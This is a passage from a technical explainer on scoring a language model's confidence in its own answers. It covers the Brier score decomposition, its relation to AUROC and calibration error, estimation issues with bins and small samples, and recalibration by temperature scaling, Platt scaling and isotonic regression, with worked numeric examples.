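The two-level evaluator's groups are right 80% and 20% of the time, each 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.5, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Its labels match these rates, so its reliability term is 0. The ranker's groups are right 100% and 0% of the time, which gives a resolution of 0.5² = 0.25, the maximum at this base rate. Its labels are off by 0.01 for half of the answers and by 0.90 for the other half, so its reliability term, the average of the two squared errors, is 0.405.

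The Brier skill score is the resolution minus the reliability term, divided by the uncertainty. An evaluator therefore does better than always forecasting the base rate only if separating the answers improves its score more than miscalibration worsens it. The ranker's reliability term is larger than its resolution, so its skill score is negative.

When a language model judges its own answers, its accuracy determines the uncertainty term. Zhu and Ebert, in a short guide for weather forecasters, stress that the term has nothing to do with forecast quality. This is true for weather because forecasters can't change how often it rains.

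### Relabelling the groups

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometric. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that the same terms are differences between three Brier scores. One is the score of the original probabilities. For another, replace each stated probability with the share of correct answers among those that received it, and score these recalibrated probabilities. The last is the score of the base rate. Then

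- reliability = B(original) − B(recalibrated)
- resolution = B(base rate) − B(recalibrated)
- uncertainty = B(base rate)

Recalibration changes the ranker's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.90 to 0, which lowers its Brier score from 0.405 to 0. The reliability term is that drop, 0.405. The resolution is 0.25, because always predicting the base rate would score 0.25 and the recalibrated ranker scores 0.

The reliability term is how much the Brier score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the observed frequency of correct answers. Resolution is how much better those corrected probabilities would score than always predicting the base rate. Someone with enough labelled examples can correct the probabilities, but Zhu and Ebert point out that no statistical correction of this kind can improve resolution. If an evaluator gives 0.8 to a group of right and wrong answers, changing that number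 for the whole group doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Siegert also argues that the base rate is often too easy a baseline, because a forecaster without the system would usually know something more. In his example, a US weather centre's model predicts average summer temperatures in Europe. These rose over the period, so a forecast based on the previous summer is a better baseline than one based on all past temperatures. Using it lowered the resolution term of a related score for continuous quantities from 0.079 to 0.043. For a language model, a similar baseline could be its known accuracy in each school subject. An evaluator that had only detected the model's weakness in law would then get no credit for it.

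Every strictly proper score splits this way, as Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. The paper also connects resolution to information. If someone who sees only evaluator A's probabilities could imitate evaluator B by adding random noise, then A's resolution is at least as high as B's. For example, the ranker's outputs reveal which answers are right, so someone who sees them could imitate the two-level evaluator. For each right answer, they would say 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 otherwise. For each wrong answer, they would say 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 otherwise. Nobody could reconstruct the ranker's outputs from the two-level evaluator's.

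### Resolution and AUROC

Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, and neither depends on the exact probabilities an evaluator states. Relabelling 0.99 and 0.90 as 0.6 and 0.1, for example, changes neither. But only AUROC depends on the order of the probabilities. If the two-level evaluator swapped its 0.8s and 0.2s, its resolution would still be 0.09, because its groups would be as distinct as before, but its AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.20. In Murphy's decomposition, the swap would affect only the reliability term, which would rise to 0.36.

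Even without such errors, the two measures weight separation differently, as their formulas for a perfectly calibrated evaluator show. Draw two answers from the test set independently and at random, so that the same answer can come up twice. Let p and q now be the probabilities that the evaluator gives to these two answers, and let E be the average over all such draws.

For AUROC, suppose p is the higher of the two. Because the evaluator is calibrated, the chance that the higher-rated answer is correct and the other wrong is p(1 − q). The chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). The difference between these is p − q. Over all draws, then, right orderings exceed wrong ones by E|p − q|. AUROC only uses draws with one correct and one wrong answer, which make up 2π(1 − π) of the total, so the margin among these is E|p − q| divided by 2π(1 − π). Since AUROC counts a tie as half, this margin is the same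 as 2·AUROC − 1:

2·AUROC − 1 = E|p − q| / (2π(1 − π))

For the Brier score, calibration makes the reliability term zero, and the skill score is resolution divided by uncertainty. The resolution of a calibrated evaluator is simply the variance of its probabilities. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so

Brier skill score = E(p − q)² / (2π(1 − π))

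The two-level evaluator gives 0.8 to half of the answers and 0.2 to the other half. Two scores drawn independently at random differ by 0.6 half of the time and are equal otherwise, so the average absolute difference is 0.3 and the average squared difference is 0.18. Dividing each by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.36. The first matches the evaluator's AUROC of 0.80, since 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6, and the second equals its skill score.

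The formula for AUROC also follows from three equations in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022), a paper on insurance pricing. The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. The version used in machine learning is a rescaled AUROC, and Wüthrich shows that for calibrated predictions it is proportional to the inequality of the predictions themselves. For calibrated medical models, *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* (Wu and Lee, 2014) interprets the Gini index as the "separation" between two randomly chosen people, and the skill score, which it calls the scaled Brier, as the squared "gain" from replacing the average risk with a personal one.

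For calibrated evaluators, AUROC depends on the average absolute difference between probabilities, and the Brier score depends on the average squared difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the two measures can rank evaluators differently, as they do for the two-level evaluator and a calibrated evaluator whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Calibrated evaluator | Average difference | Average squared difference | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score |
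|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.36 |
| Evenly spread | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

The evenly spread evaluator almost never gives two answers the same probability, so it avoids the ties that lower the two-level evaluator's AUROC. But many of the differences between its probabilities are tiny and add little to the Brier score's discrimination term once squared. It therefore has the better AUROC and the worse Brier score. Miscalibration can't explain this, because both evaluators are perfectly calibrated.

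*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such reversals. It uses the Lorenz curve, another tool from the study of inequality, which plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. An evaluator's curve plots the share of its total probability that goes to the lowest-rated 10%, 20% and so on of the answers. If two calibrated evaluators' curves don't cross, the one with the lower curve is at least as good on AUROC and on every proper score. The curves of the two evaluators in the table cross twice, at 40% and 60% of the answers. Delong and Wüthrich consider it very rare in practice for curves not to cross.

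Wüthrich proves that among calibrated predictors with access to the same information, the one that states the true probabilities has the highest Gini index, and so the highest AUROC. That predictor also has the best expected Brier score, so the two measures can disagree only about predictors that don't state the true probabilities or that have different information.

Wu and Lee's simulations suggest where the disagreement matters. In each, they added one of two new test results to a model that predicts a disease from a patient's ordinary risk factors. One result was equally informative for everyone, while the other was informative mainly for patients in the "gray zone", whose predicted risk was close to the average.

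| Model | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk factors | 0.822 | 0.306 |
| With the equally informative result | 0.841 | 0.344 |
| With the gray-zone result | 0.844 | 0.363 |

The two improved models have almost the same AUROC, but the one with the gray-zone result has a clearly higher skill score. That result moved many patients from the middle of the scale towards the ends, which increased the large differences. Wu and Lee recommend the skill score partly for this sensitivity. Their simulation doesn't show that the sensitivity is always desirable, since they chose a test result that would bring it out. A similar situation could arise with an evaluator of a language model's answers if it gave most of them a probability near the base rate and then gained a way to check those answers in particular.

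### How the score weighs the two

Kadavath and colleagues recommended the Brier score because it combines discrimination with calibration. The decomposition confirms this and shows that the two have equal weight, so reducing the reliability term by 0.01 improves the score exactly as much as increasing resolution by 0.01. This weighting follows from squaring the error and was not chosen for language models.

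A badly calibrated evaluator can therefore get a good score. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.9 to all five correct answers in the example and 0.4 to all five wrong ones. Its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085, much better than the two-level evaluator's 0.16, but its ECE is 0.25, while the two-level evaluator's is 0.

An evaluator that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly could be even worse calibrated and still have a better Brier score than the two-level evaluator. Its resolution is 0.25 here, so its score is better as long as its reliability term is below 0.16. For example, an evaluator that gave 0.61 to every right answer and 0.39 to every wrong one would have an ECE of 0.39 and a Brier score of 0.152.

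Whether this is a flaw depends on how the probabilities will be used. If someone will recalibrate them, the evaluator with 0.9 and 0.4 is the better choice, since its score could fall to 0 while the two-level evaluator's would stay at 0.16. If users will read the probabilities as they are, the low score hides serious miscalibration. Krikella and Dubin (2024), in *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, cite this as a limitation of the Brier score in medicine and advise examining calibration and discrimination separately.

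Conversely, good calibration can make up for weak discrimination. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four institutions' forecasts of whether a solar flare of a certain strength would occur the next day. All four covered the same days, so they had the same uncertainty term, 0.211.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
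| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 |

The Dublin forecasts separated flare days from quiet days about as well as the Belgian ones and much better than the Korean ones. They had the worst Brier score because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A user who could recalibrate them would still prefer them to the Korean forecasts.

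A different proper score can change this order too. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is infinite if a forecaster rules out something that then happens. The Korean forecasts got an infinite score and the Dublin ones got 0.587. This reverses their order under the Brier score, although both scores combine calibration with discrimination.

It is possible to change the weights, though there is a price. Krikella and Dubin use the fact that each squared error can be written as

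(y − q)² = (y − q)(1 − 2q) + q(1 − q)

For a calibrated evaluator, (y − q)(1 − 2q) is zero on average. The other part of the score, q(1 − q), is small when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Krikella and Dubin give weight α to the calibration part and 1 − α to the other part, so α = 0.5 gives half the Brier score. They used this weighted score to decide how many similar patients a model should learn from before making a prediction for a new patient.

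But with any other weight, the measure is no longer proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and α is 0.6, the evaluator gets its best expected result by reporting 65%. The q(1 − q) term also depends only on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, not on whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. If one quality matters more than the other, reporting the reliability and resolution terms alongside the Brier score is safer than reweighting the score.

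### Estimating the terms from a finite test

The Brier score can be computed without grouping answers, but splitting it into parts requires grouping them by the probability the evaluator gave. When an evaluator uses only a few values, such as round percentages, each group may contain enough answers to give a usable success rate. Values of P(True) that come from a model's internal scores are nearly all different. If no two are the same, each group contains one answer, and its success rate is either 0 or 1. Recalibration would then replace every probability with the outcome itself, so the resolution would equal the uncertainty and the reliability term would equal the whole Brier score. The evaluator would seem to discriminate perfectly, regardless of which probabilities it gave.

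The usual solution is to put similar probabilities into bins, as for ECE. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two further terms account for variation within the bins:

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

V is the average variance of the probabilities within each bin, and C is twice their average covariance with the outcomes. C is positive if, within a bin, correct answers tend to get higher probabilities. For 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the true Brier score was 0.19, but the sum of the three usual terms was up to 25% too high when there were few bins.

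The effect on the overconfident ranker is larger. If 0.90 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, all ten answers form a single group with an average probability of 0.945 and a success rate of 0.5. The reliability term is 0.445² = 0.198, and the resolution is 0 even though the ranker separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The three terms add up to 0.448, while the Brier score is 0.405. The gap of 0.043 equals C (0.045) minus V (0.002).

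Researchers disagree about where this remainder belongs. Stephenson and colleagues add it to the resolution, because it is hard to remove by relabelling the probabilities one for one. Siegert defines the terms as score differences, which puts the remainder in the reliability term. For the ranker in a single bin, including it in the resolution gives a reliability term of 0.198 and a resolution of 0.043, while including it in the reliability term gives 0.155 and 0. Published values are therefore hard to compare unless researchers state both the bins and the convention they used.

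Small samples also bias the terms. Suppose the two-level evaluator is truly calibrated, so that in the long run exactly 80% of the answers it gives 0.8 are correct. In a test with five answers in each group, often three or all five will be correct instead of four. Each such deviation adds to the reliability term, and none can make it negative. Over many tests of this size, the term would average 0.16/5 = 0.032, although its true value is 0.

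For a calibrated evaluator, the expected excess is roughly the number of groups times the average of q(1 − q), divided by the number of answers. With ten groups and an average of 0.16, the excess is 0.016 for 100 answers and 0.0016 for 1,000. The first figure is larger than the reliability terms of three of the four solar flare forecasters.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) found that the standard method overestimates the reliability term and underestimates the uncertainty term, while the resolution term can be off in either direction. They also showed that no unbiased decomposition exists, although one can reduce the bias. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* (2011) warns that the estimated terms overstate how much recalibration could improve the score. The formula derives the recalibrated probabilities from the same outcomes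 used to score them, so recalibration fitted on one set of answers and scored on another will usually bring a smaller improvement, or sometimes none.

### A method without bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, proposed a way to avoid choosing bins. It assumes only that answers with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower ones. Isotonic regression then uses the data to determine both the recalibrated probabilities and how the answers are grouped.

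The calculation starts with the answers in order of stated probability, each in its own group with a success rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher success rate than the next group up, the procedure merges the two and gives them their joint rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall. Here are six answers, three of them correct:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Recalibrated probability |
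|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer at 0.3 comes before a wrong one at 0.4, so the procedure merges them into a group with a rate of 0.5. The next answer, at 0.6, is also wrong, so the procedure adds it to the group, which lowers the rate to one third. No further merging is needed.

The original probabilities score 0.187, the recalibrated ones 0.111 and the base rate 0.25. Siegert's differences therefore give a reliability term of 0.187 − 0.111 = 0.076 and a resolution term of 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. With six separate groups, Murphy's formula would have given a reliability of 0.187 and a resolution of 0.25.

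The terms always add up exactly and are never negative. They equal Murphy's terms when the success rates of the original groups rise with the stated probability, as they do for the two-level evaluator and the ranker. Dimitriadis and colleagues propose the reliability term to replace binned calibration errors such as ECE, and the resolution term as an alternative to AUROC. They quote a recent review that says the arbitrary choice of bins lets analysts "fudge results", intentionally or not.

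The assumption about order affects the result. For the two-level evaluator with its labels reversed, the procedure merges everything into one group with a rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0 instead of 0.09, and the reliability term is 0.27. For most purposes this is more sensible than Murphy's answer, because an evaluator that is systematically backwards has not separated the answers in the way a user would expect. But if a model were less accurate at 0.99 confidence than at 0.90, perhaps because it is most certain about popular misconceptions, the procedure would merge the two levels and hide that pattern.

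The method also doesn't remove the small-sample bias. The reliability term can't be negative, so if an evaluator is truly calibrated, chance can only push the term above zero. To judge whether a term is too large to be due to chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's recalibrated probabilities would typically differ from its original ones in a test of the same size.

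### Comparing two evaluators on the same answers

The overall Brier score is easier to estimate than its parts. It is an average over answers, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by √N. When two evaluators judge the same answers, one should calculate the difference between their squared errors for each answer and work with those differences:

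standard error of the difference = (standard deviation of the N differences) / √N

This matters because evaluators tend to do badly on the same answers. Suppose the two-level evaluator judges 1,000 answers with the same pattern as before, and a copy assigns 0.9 and 0.1 where the original assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The copy's squared error is lower by 0.03 on each of 800 answers and higher by 0.17 on each of the other 200, so its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the original.

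The differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error is 0.08/√1000 = 0.0025. The gap of 0.01 is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ignoring the pairing and combining the standard errors of the two separate scores would give 0.0126, and the same gap would look like noise.

There is no equally simple formula for the reliability and resolution terms. Instead, one can draw new test sets at random from the existing answers, with replacement, recalculate the terms for both evaluators each time, and see how much the differences vary.

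Both methods assume that the answers are independent. If a test contains 30 sampled answers to each question, as in the data Kadavath and colleagues used to train P(IK), an evaluator that misjudges a question may be wrong about all 30. One should then either average the differences within each question and use the number of questions as N, or redraw whole questions instead of single answers.

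## Why the best AUROC and the best calibration can come from different evaluators

AUROC depends only on the order of an evaluator's probabilities, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, which keeps higher probabilities higher. The Brier score and the calibration error depend on the probabilities themselves, so the same transformation can change them greatly. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore use the ROC curve to judge only discrimination, and check calibration with a separate graph.

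The table uses the two-level evaluator to show how large the change can be. The evaluator's two groups of answers remain 80% and 20% correct, and only the probabilities assigned to them change.

| Better group | Worse group | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.482 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.482 |

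Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the last two versions do much worse than an evaluator with no information, one because it is overconfident and the other because it is underconfident. AUROC alone would not distinguish the four versions.

### Calibration without information

Like the constant evaluator, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains every other day is calibrated but of little use, as Berta, Bach and Jordan point out in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023).

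*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95, which gives it an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B is right 40% of the time, but it states 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so it has an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who acted only on Model B's 0.6 predictions would never lose money.

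Galil and colleagues point out that the Brier score also fails to show Model B's advantage. Scored only on whether each prediction is right, Model A gets 0.0475 and Model B gets 0.16. But Model A's better score comes entirely from its accuracy, and the Brier skill score reverses the order, with 0 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an AI agent to state at each step of a task how likely it was to eventually succeed. Before training, its average confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Four versions of the training lowered its Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always answering 5.7% would have scored 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate, and uses AUROC and the success rate of the agent's most confident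 steps as evidence that it learned more than that.

Some training methods improve calibration but worsen discrimination. *Label smoothing*, for example, trains a classifier to aim for slightly less than full certainty. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that it reduced overconfidence in image classifiers, but also left correct predictions underconfident and made the confidences of right and wrong predictions overlap more. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that popular calibration methods also made errors harder to detect on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

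The 2023 paper attributes this to calibration and error detection having different goals. Calibration requires 70% of the predictions made at a confidence of 0.7 to be right, so right and wrong predictions are mixed, while error detection works best when they are fully separated. The two goals agree at the ends of the scale, since a group given a probability of 1 should contain only correct answers. The paper also found that calibration and error detection could improve together.

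### How a good ranker ends up badly calibrated

One cause can be how people choose an evaluator's settings, such as the wording of its prompt. If they pick the setting with the highest AUROC, they ignore calibration. Krikella and Dubin describe this practice in personalised medicine, where several research groups predicted a patient's outcome with a model trained on the most similar past patients and used AUROC to choose how many of those patients to include. In Krikella and Dubin's simulations, AUROC rose slightly and then fell as that number grew, while calibration followed a roughly quadratic curve, so the number with the best AUROC did not necessarily give good calibration.

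Researchers probably often select evaluators by AUROC, because they report it far more often than the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, followed by AUROC, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

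A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration without affecting AUROC. Suppose the two-level evaluator is tuned on questions the model gets right half the time, and the model then gets only 10% right on a harder set. If the evaluator still gives 0.8 to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, its AUROC is still 0.80, because AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

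But wrong answers are now nine times as common as correct ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the evaluator assigns 80 correct answers and 180 wrong ones a probability of 0.8, so only 31% of these are correct. It assigns the other 20 correct answers and 720 wrong ones a probability of 0.2, so 2.7% of those are correct. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.256. Its Brier score stays at 0.16, which is worse than the 0.09 it would now get by giving every answer a probability of 0.1.

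The correction is simple if one knows the new base rate. The odds of being correct, q/(1 − q), were 1 to 1 across the original questions and are 1 to 9 across the new ones, so the correction divides each stated probability's odds by 9. This turns 0.8 into 0.31 and 0.2 into 0.027, and lowers the Brier score to 0.075. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) mentions a related problem, which is that logistic regression, a standard statistical model, can give biased probabilities for rare events while still ranking the cases well.

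### Overconfidence that grows during training

Calibration can also get worse while a classifier is still learning to separate the classes. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked an image classifier during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They split its log loss, the average logarithmic score, into a calibration error and a *refinement error*, the loss that would remain after perfectly relabelling the predicted probabilities. (For the Brier score, the refinement error is the uncertainty minus the resolution.) The two errors reached their lowest values at different points in training.

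They suggest that this can happen because a network that already separates its training examples well can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain about them. This makes it overconfident on new examples, where it makes more mistakes. Meanwhile, it may still be learning features that help separate new examples, so its refinement error keeps falling. Stopping training when the total loss is lowest therefore leaves neither calibration error nor refinement error at its minimum.

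Berta and colleagues analyse a much simpler case of the same separation, a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the order of the examples, but it moves every probability further from 0.5. The ratios between the weights determine how well the classifier discriminates, and their overall size determines how extreme its probabilities are. Only one size gives calibrated probabilities, and training doesn't necessarily produce it.

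The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On the programming problems of HumanEval+, its AUROC improved from 0.802 to 0.821, while its ECE worsened slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083. On the harder LiveCodeBench v5, its AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.693, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.478 to 0.522.

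Overall ECE on LiveCodeBench v5 nevertheless fell from 0.482 to 0.393, probably because the model solved more problems. (By the paper's definition, the overconfidence measure can't exceed the ECE, so Ma and colleagues presumably averaged it over the overconfident bins only.) On mathematics problems, training increased overconfidence but lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749. Training for correct answers can therefore increase overconfidence while either improving or worsening ranking.

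### Pooling several tasks

A test set often combines tasks on which the evaluator is miscalibrated in different ways. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half are about law, and an evaluator gives every answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. The model is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions. The evaluator is underconfident about history and overconfident about law, but its ECE over the whole test set is 0 because 70% of all the answers are correct.

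The evaluator that gives every answer 0.7 has a pooled AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.21. Correcting each subject separately changes the score to 0.9 for history answers and 0.5 for law answers, which lowers the Brier score to 0.17 and raises AUROC to 0.74. A strictly increasing change to the scores would leave AUROC the same, but this correction turns the same 0.7 into two different scores. A single correction for the whole test set would give every answer the same new score, so it could not raise AUROC.

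The pooled AUROC of 0.74 is also easy to misread. Within each subject, the corrected evaluator's AUROC is still 0.5, so it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The pooled figure is higher only because the evaluator gives lower confidence to law answers, which are wrong more often.

Hathidara measured this difference for the agent, which attempted each of several household tasks multiple times in a text-based environment. Over the first three steps, the untrained agent's confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.825 for comparisons between different tasks, but only 0.606 for comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training raised the pooled AUROC to between 0.737 and 0.790, as the agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Its ability to recognise which attempts at the same task would fail did not detectably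 improve.

A rule that uses only the step number, giving later steps lower scores, can produce a high pooled AUROC. Over whole attempts, this rule had a higher AUROC than the agent's own confidence, presumably because failed attempts ran longer. It was no better than chance over the first three steps.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

An ideal evaluator would have both the best calibration and the best AUROC. For each answer, it would output the true probability that the answer is correct, given all the information available to it. It would be calibrated by definition and, as shown earlier, have the lowest expected Brier score.

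It also has the highest possible AUROC. The pair calculation in the previous section shows that in every pair where one answer has a higher true probability, ranking that answer first is right more often than wrong, so no other order can do better on average.

Menon and colleagues prove a converse, that an evaluator with the highest possible AUROC that is also calibrated must give each answer its true probability of being correct. The best rankers are strictly increasing functions of the true probability, so each one gives a score f(p) to all the answers whose true probability is p, and to no others. A share p of those answers is correct, so calibration requires f(p) to equal p. To turn a best ranker into the best possible evaluator, one therefore only has to replace each score with the share of answers given that score that are correct.

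The conflict arises because real evaluators fall short of this ideal. The overconfident ranker orders the answers correctly but assigns them the wrong probabilities. The two-level evaluator assigns each group the right probability but can't separate the answers within it. Menon and colleagues note that the same can happen within a family of models. If no model in the family can express the true probabilities, the one that ranks best may not have the lowest squared error.

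Choosing between the model with the best AUROC and the one with the best squared error sometimes makes little difference. On 8,668 hospital test results, Menon and colleagues got the best AUROC, 0.7081, from a model they had trained to rank cases and then recalibrated. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.7066 but the best squared error, 0.0458 against 0.0460. Both gaps are within the reported margins of error.

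Galil and colleagues tested 523 image classifiers and found that the one with the best AUROC was not always the best calibrated. In a family of networks called DLA, larger models had better AUROC but worse ECE, while the reverse was true in another family, XCiT. But some vision transformers did better than all the other architectures on both measures, and knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, also tended to improve both. These results suggest that there is no fixed trade-off between the two.

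When data is limited, an evaluator with useful information can have better AUROC but worse calibration than a simpler one. Suppose an evaluator sorts answers into two equally large groups, one with 55% correct and the other with 45%, but must estimate these rates from 25 labelled answers in each group. A simpler evaluator ignores the groups and estimates one overall rate from all 50.

Estimating a success rate a from n answers adds a(1 − a)/n to the expected Brier score, because the estimate will usually be slightly wrong. This adds 0.0099 for the grouped evaluator and 0.0050 for the simpler one. Grouping improves resolution by only 0.0025, which is less than the extra estimation error, so the grouped evaluator has the worse expected Brier score, 0.257 against 0.255. But its expected AUROC is about 0.53, against 0.50 for the simpler one, because its two estimates are usually in the right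 order. With 100 labelled answers the Brier scores would be about equal, and with more the grouped evaluator would be better on both measures.

### Recalibrating the overconfident ranker

Instead of replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, recalibration can apply a formula fitted to labelled examples. Many such formulas work with the logarithm of the odds:

z = ln(q / (1 − q))

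The value z is 0 when the probability is 0.5, positive above 0.5 and negative below it. When P(True) comes from a model's raw scores, z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False".

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks, divides z by one positive number T, called the temperature:

q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves every probability away from it. The method has only one number to fit, so it needs few labelled examples. (This temperature has the same mathematical role as the sampling temperature, but here it changes only the stated probabilities and not the answers.)

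The overconfident ranker rates its correct answers at 0.99 (z = 4.60) and its wrong ones at 0.90 (z = 2.20). A temperature of about 6 gives the lowest Brier score. It changes 0.99 to 0.68 and 0.90 to 0.59, which lowers the Brier score from 0.405 to 0.225. Researchers usually choose the temperature by the logarithmic score instead, which gives about 5.1 here and nearly the same Brier score.

The result is barely better than always predicting 0.5. Dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign, so temperature scaling can't move a probability across 0.5. The ranker should give wrong answers a probability near 0, but no temperature can bring those probabilities below 0.5. A higher temperature would lower them a little further, but it would make the probabilities of the correct answers worse.

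ECE hardly changes, from 0.455 to 0.454. The temperature lowers the probability of both wrong and correct answers by 0.31, and ECE weights the improvement on the wrong answers and the damage on the correct ones equally. The Brier score improves because it squares the errors, so one very large error adds more to the score than two moderate ones.

*Platt scaling* fits a slope a and a shift b:

q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

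The shift changes every value of z by the same amount, so it can move probabilities across 0.5. For the ranker, the best place for the new 0.5 is halfway between 2.20 and 4.60. With the slope left at 1, a shift of −3.40 turns 0.99 into 0.77 and 0.90 into 0.23, which lowers the Brier score to 0.054. A larger slope then moves the two values further apart.

*Isotonic regression*, the merging procedure described earlier, finds the non-decreasing relabelling of the scores with the lowest squared error, without assuming any formula. For the ranker, this relabelling assigns 1 to the correct answers and 0 to the wrong ones.

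| Recalibration of the ranker | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| Temperature of 6 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.454 | 0.225 |
| Shift only | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.054 |
| Slope of 2 and shift | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last rows are too optimistic because the correction was fitted and scored on the same ten answers. Menon and colleagues warn about this in isotonic regression. If the highest-scoring training example happens to be positive, the method gives a probability of 1 to every later example with a higher score.

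In the 2023 paper, Berta and colleagues use Laplace smoothing to reduce the problem. In its usual form, this adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. The ranker's two values would then be 6/7 and 1/7 (about 0.86 and 0.14), giving a Brier score of about 0.020.

Whether a temperature is enough depends on the evaluator's error. In the linear model that Berta and colleagues analyse, the right temperature removes all calibration error if both outcomes are equally common; otherwise the classifier also needs a shift. Self-evaluation often needs a shift because the model's accuracy is rarely exactly 50% and varies between question sets. Dividing the odds by 9 in the base-rate example was a shift alone, with b = −ln 9 ≈ −2.2. A single temperature can still help a lot when the main problem is overconfidence in both directions. Kadavath and colleagues found that it was enough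 for a model trained with human feedback.

On a text-classification dataset, Menon and colleagues recalibrated logistic regression with isotonic regression, which reduced its squared error from 0.0579 to 0.0423 and left its AUROC at 0.9836. On the hospital data, the same method slightly increased the squared error, from 0.0458 to 0.0461. They concluded that most of the error there came from how the model ranked the cases, which recalibration could not fix.

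### When recalibration changes the ranking

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling leave AUROC unchanged when each answer has a single probability, every answer is scaled with the same parameters, and the Platt slope is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it can give several answers the same probability.

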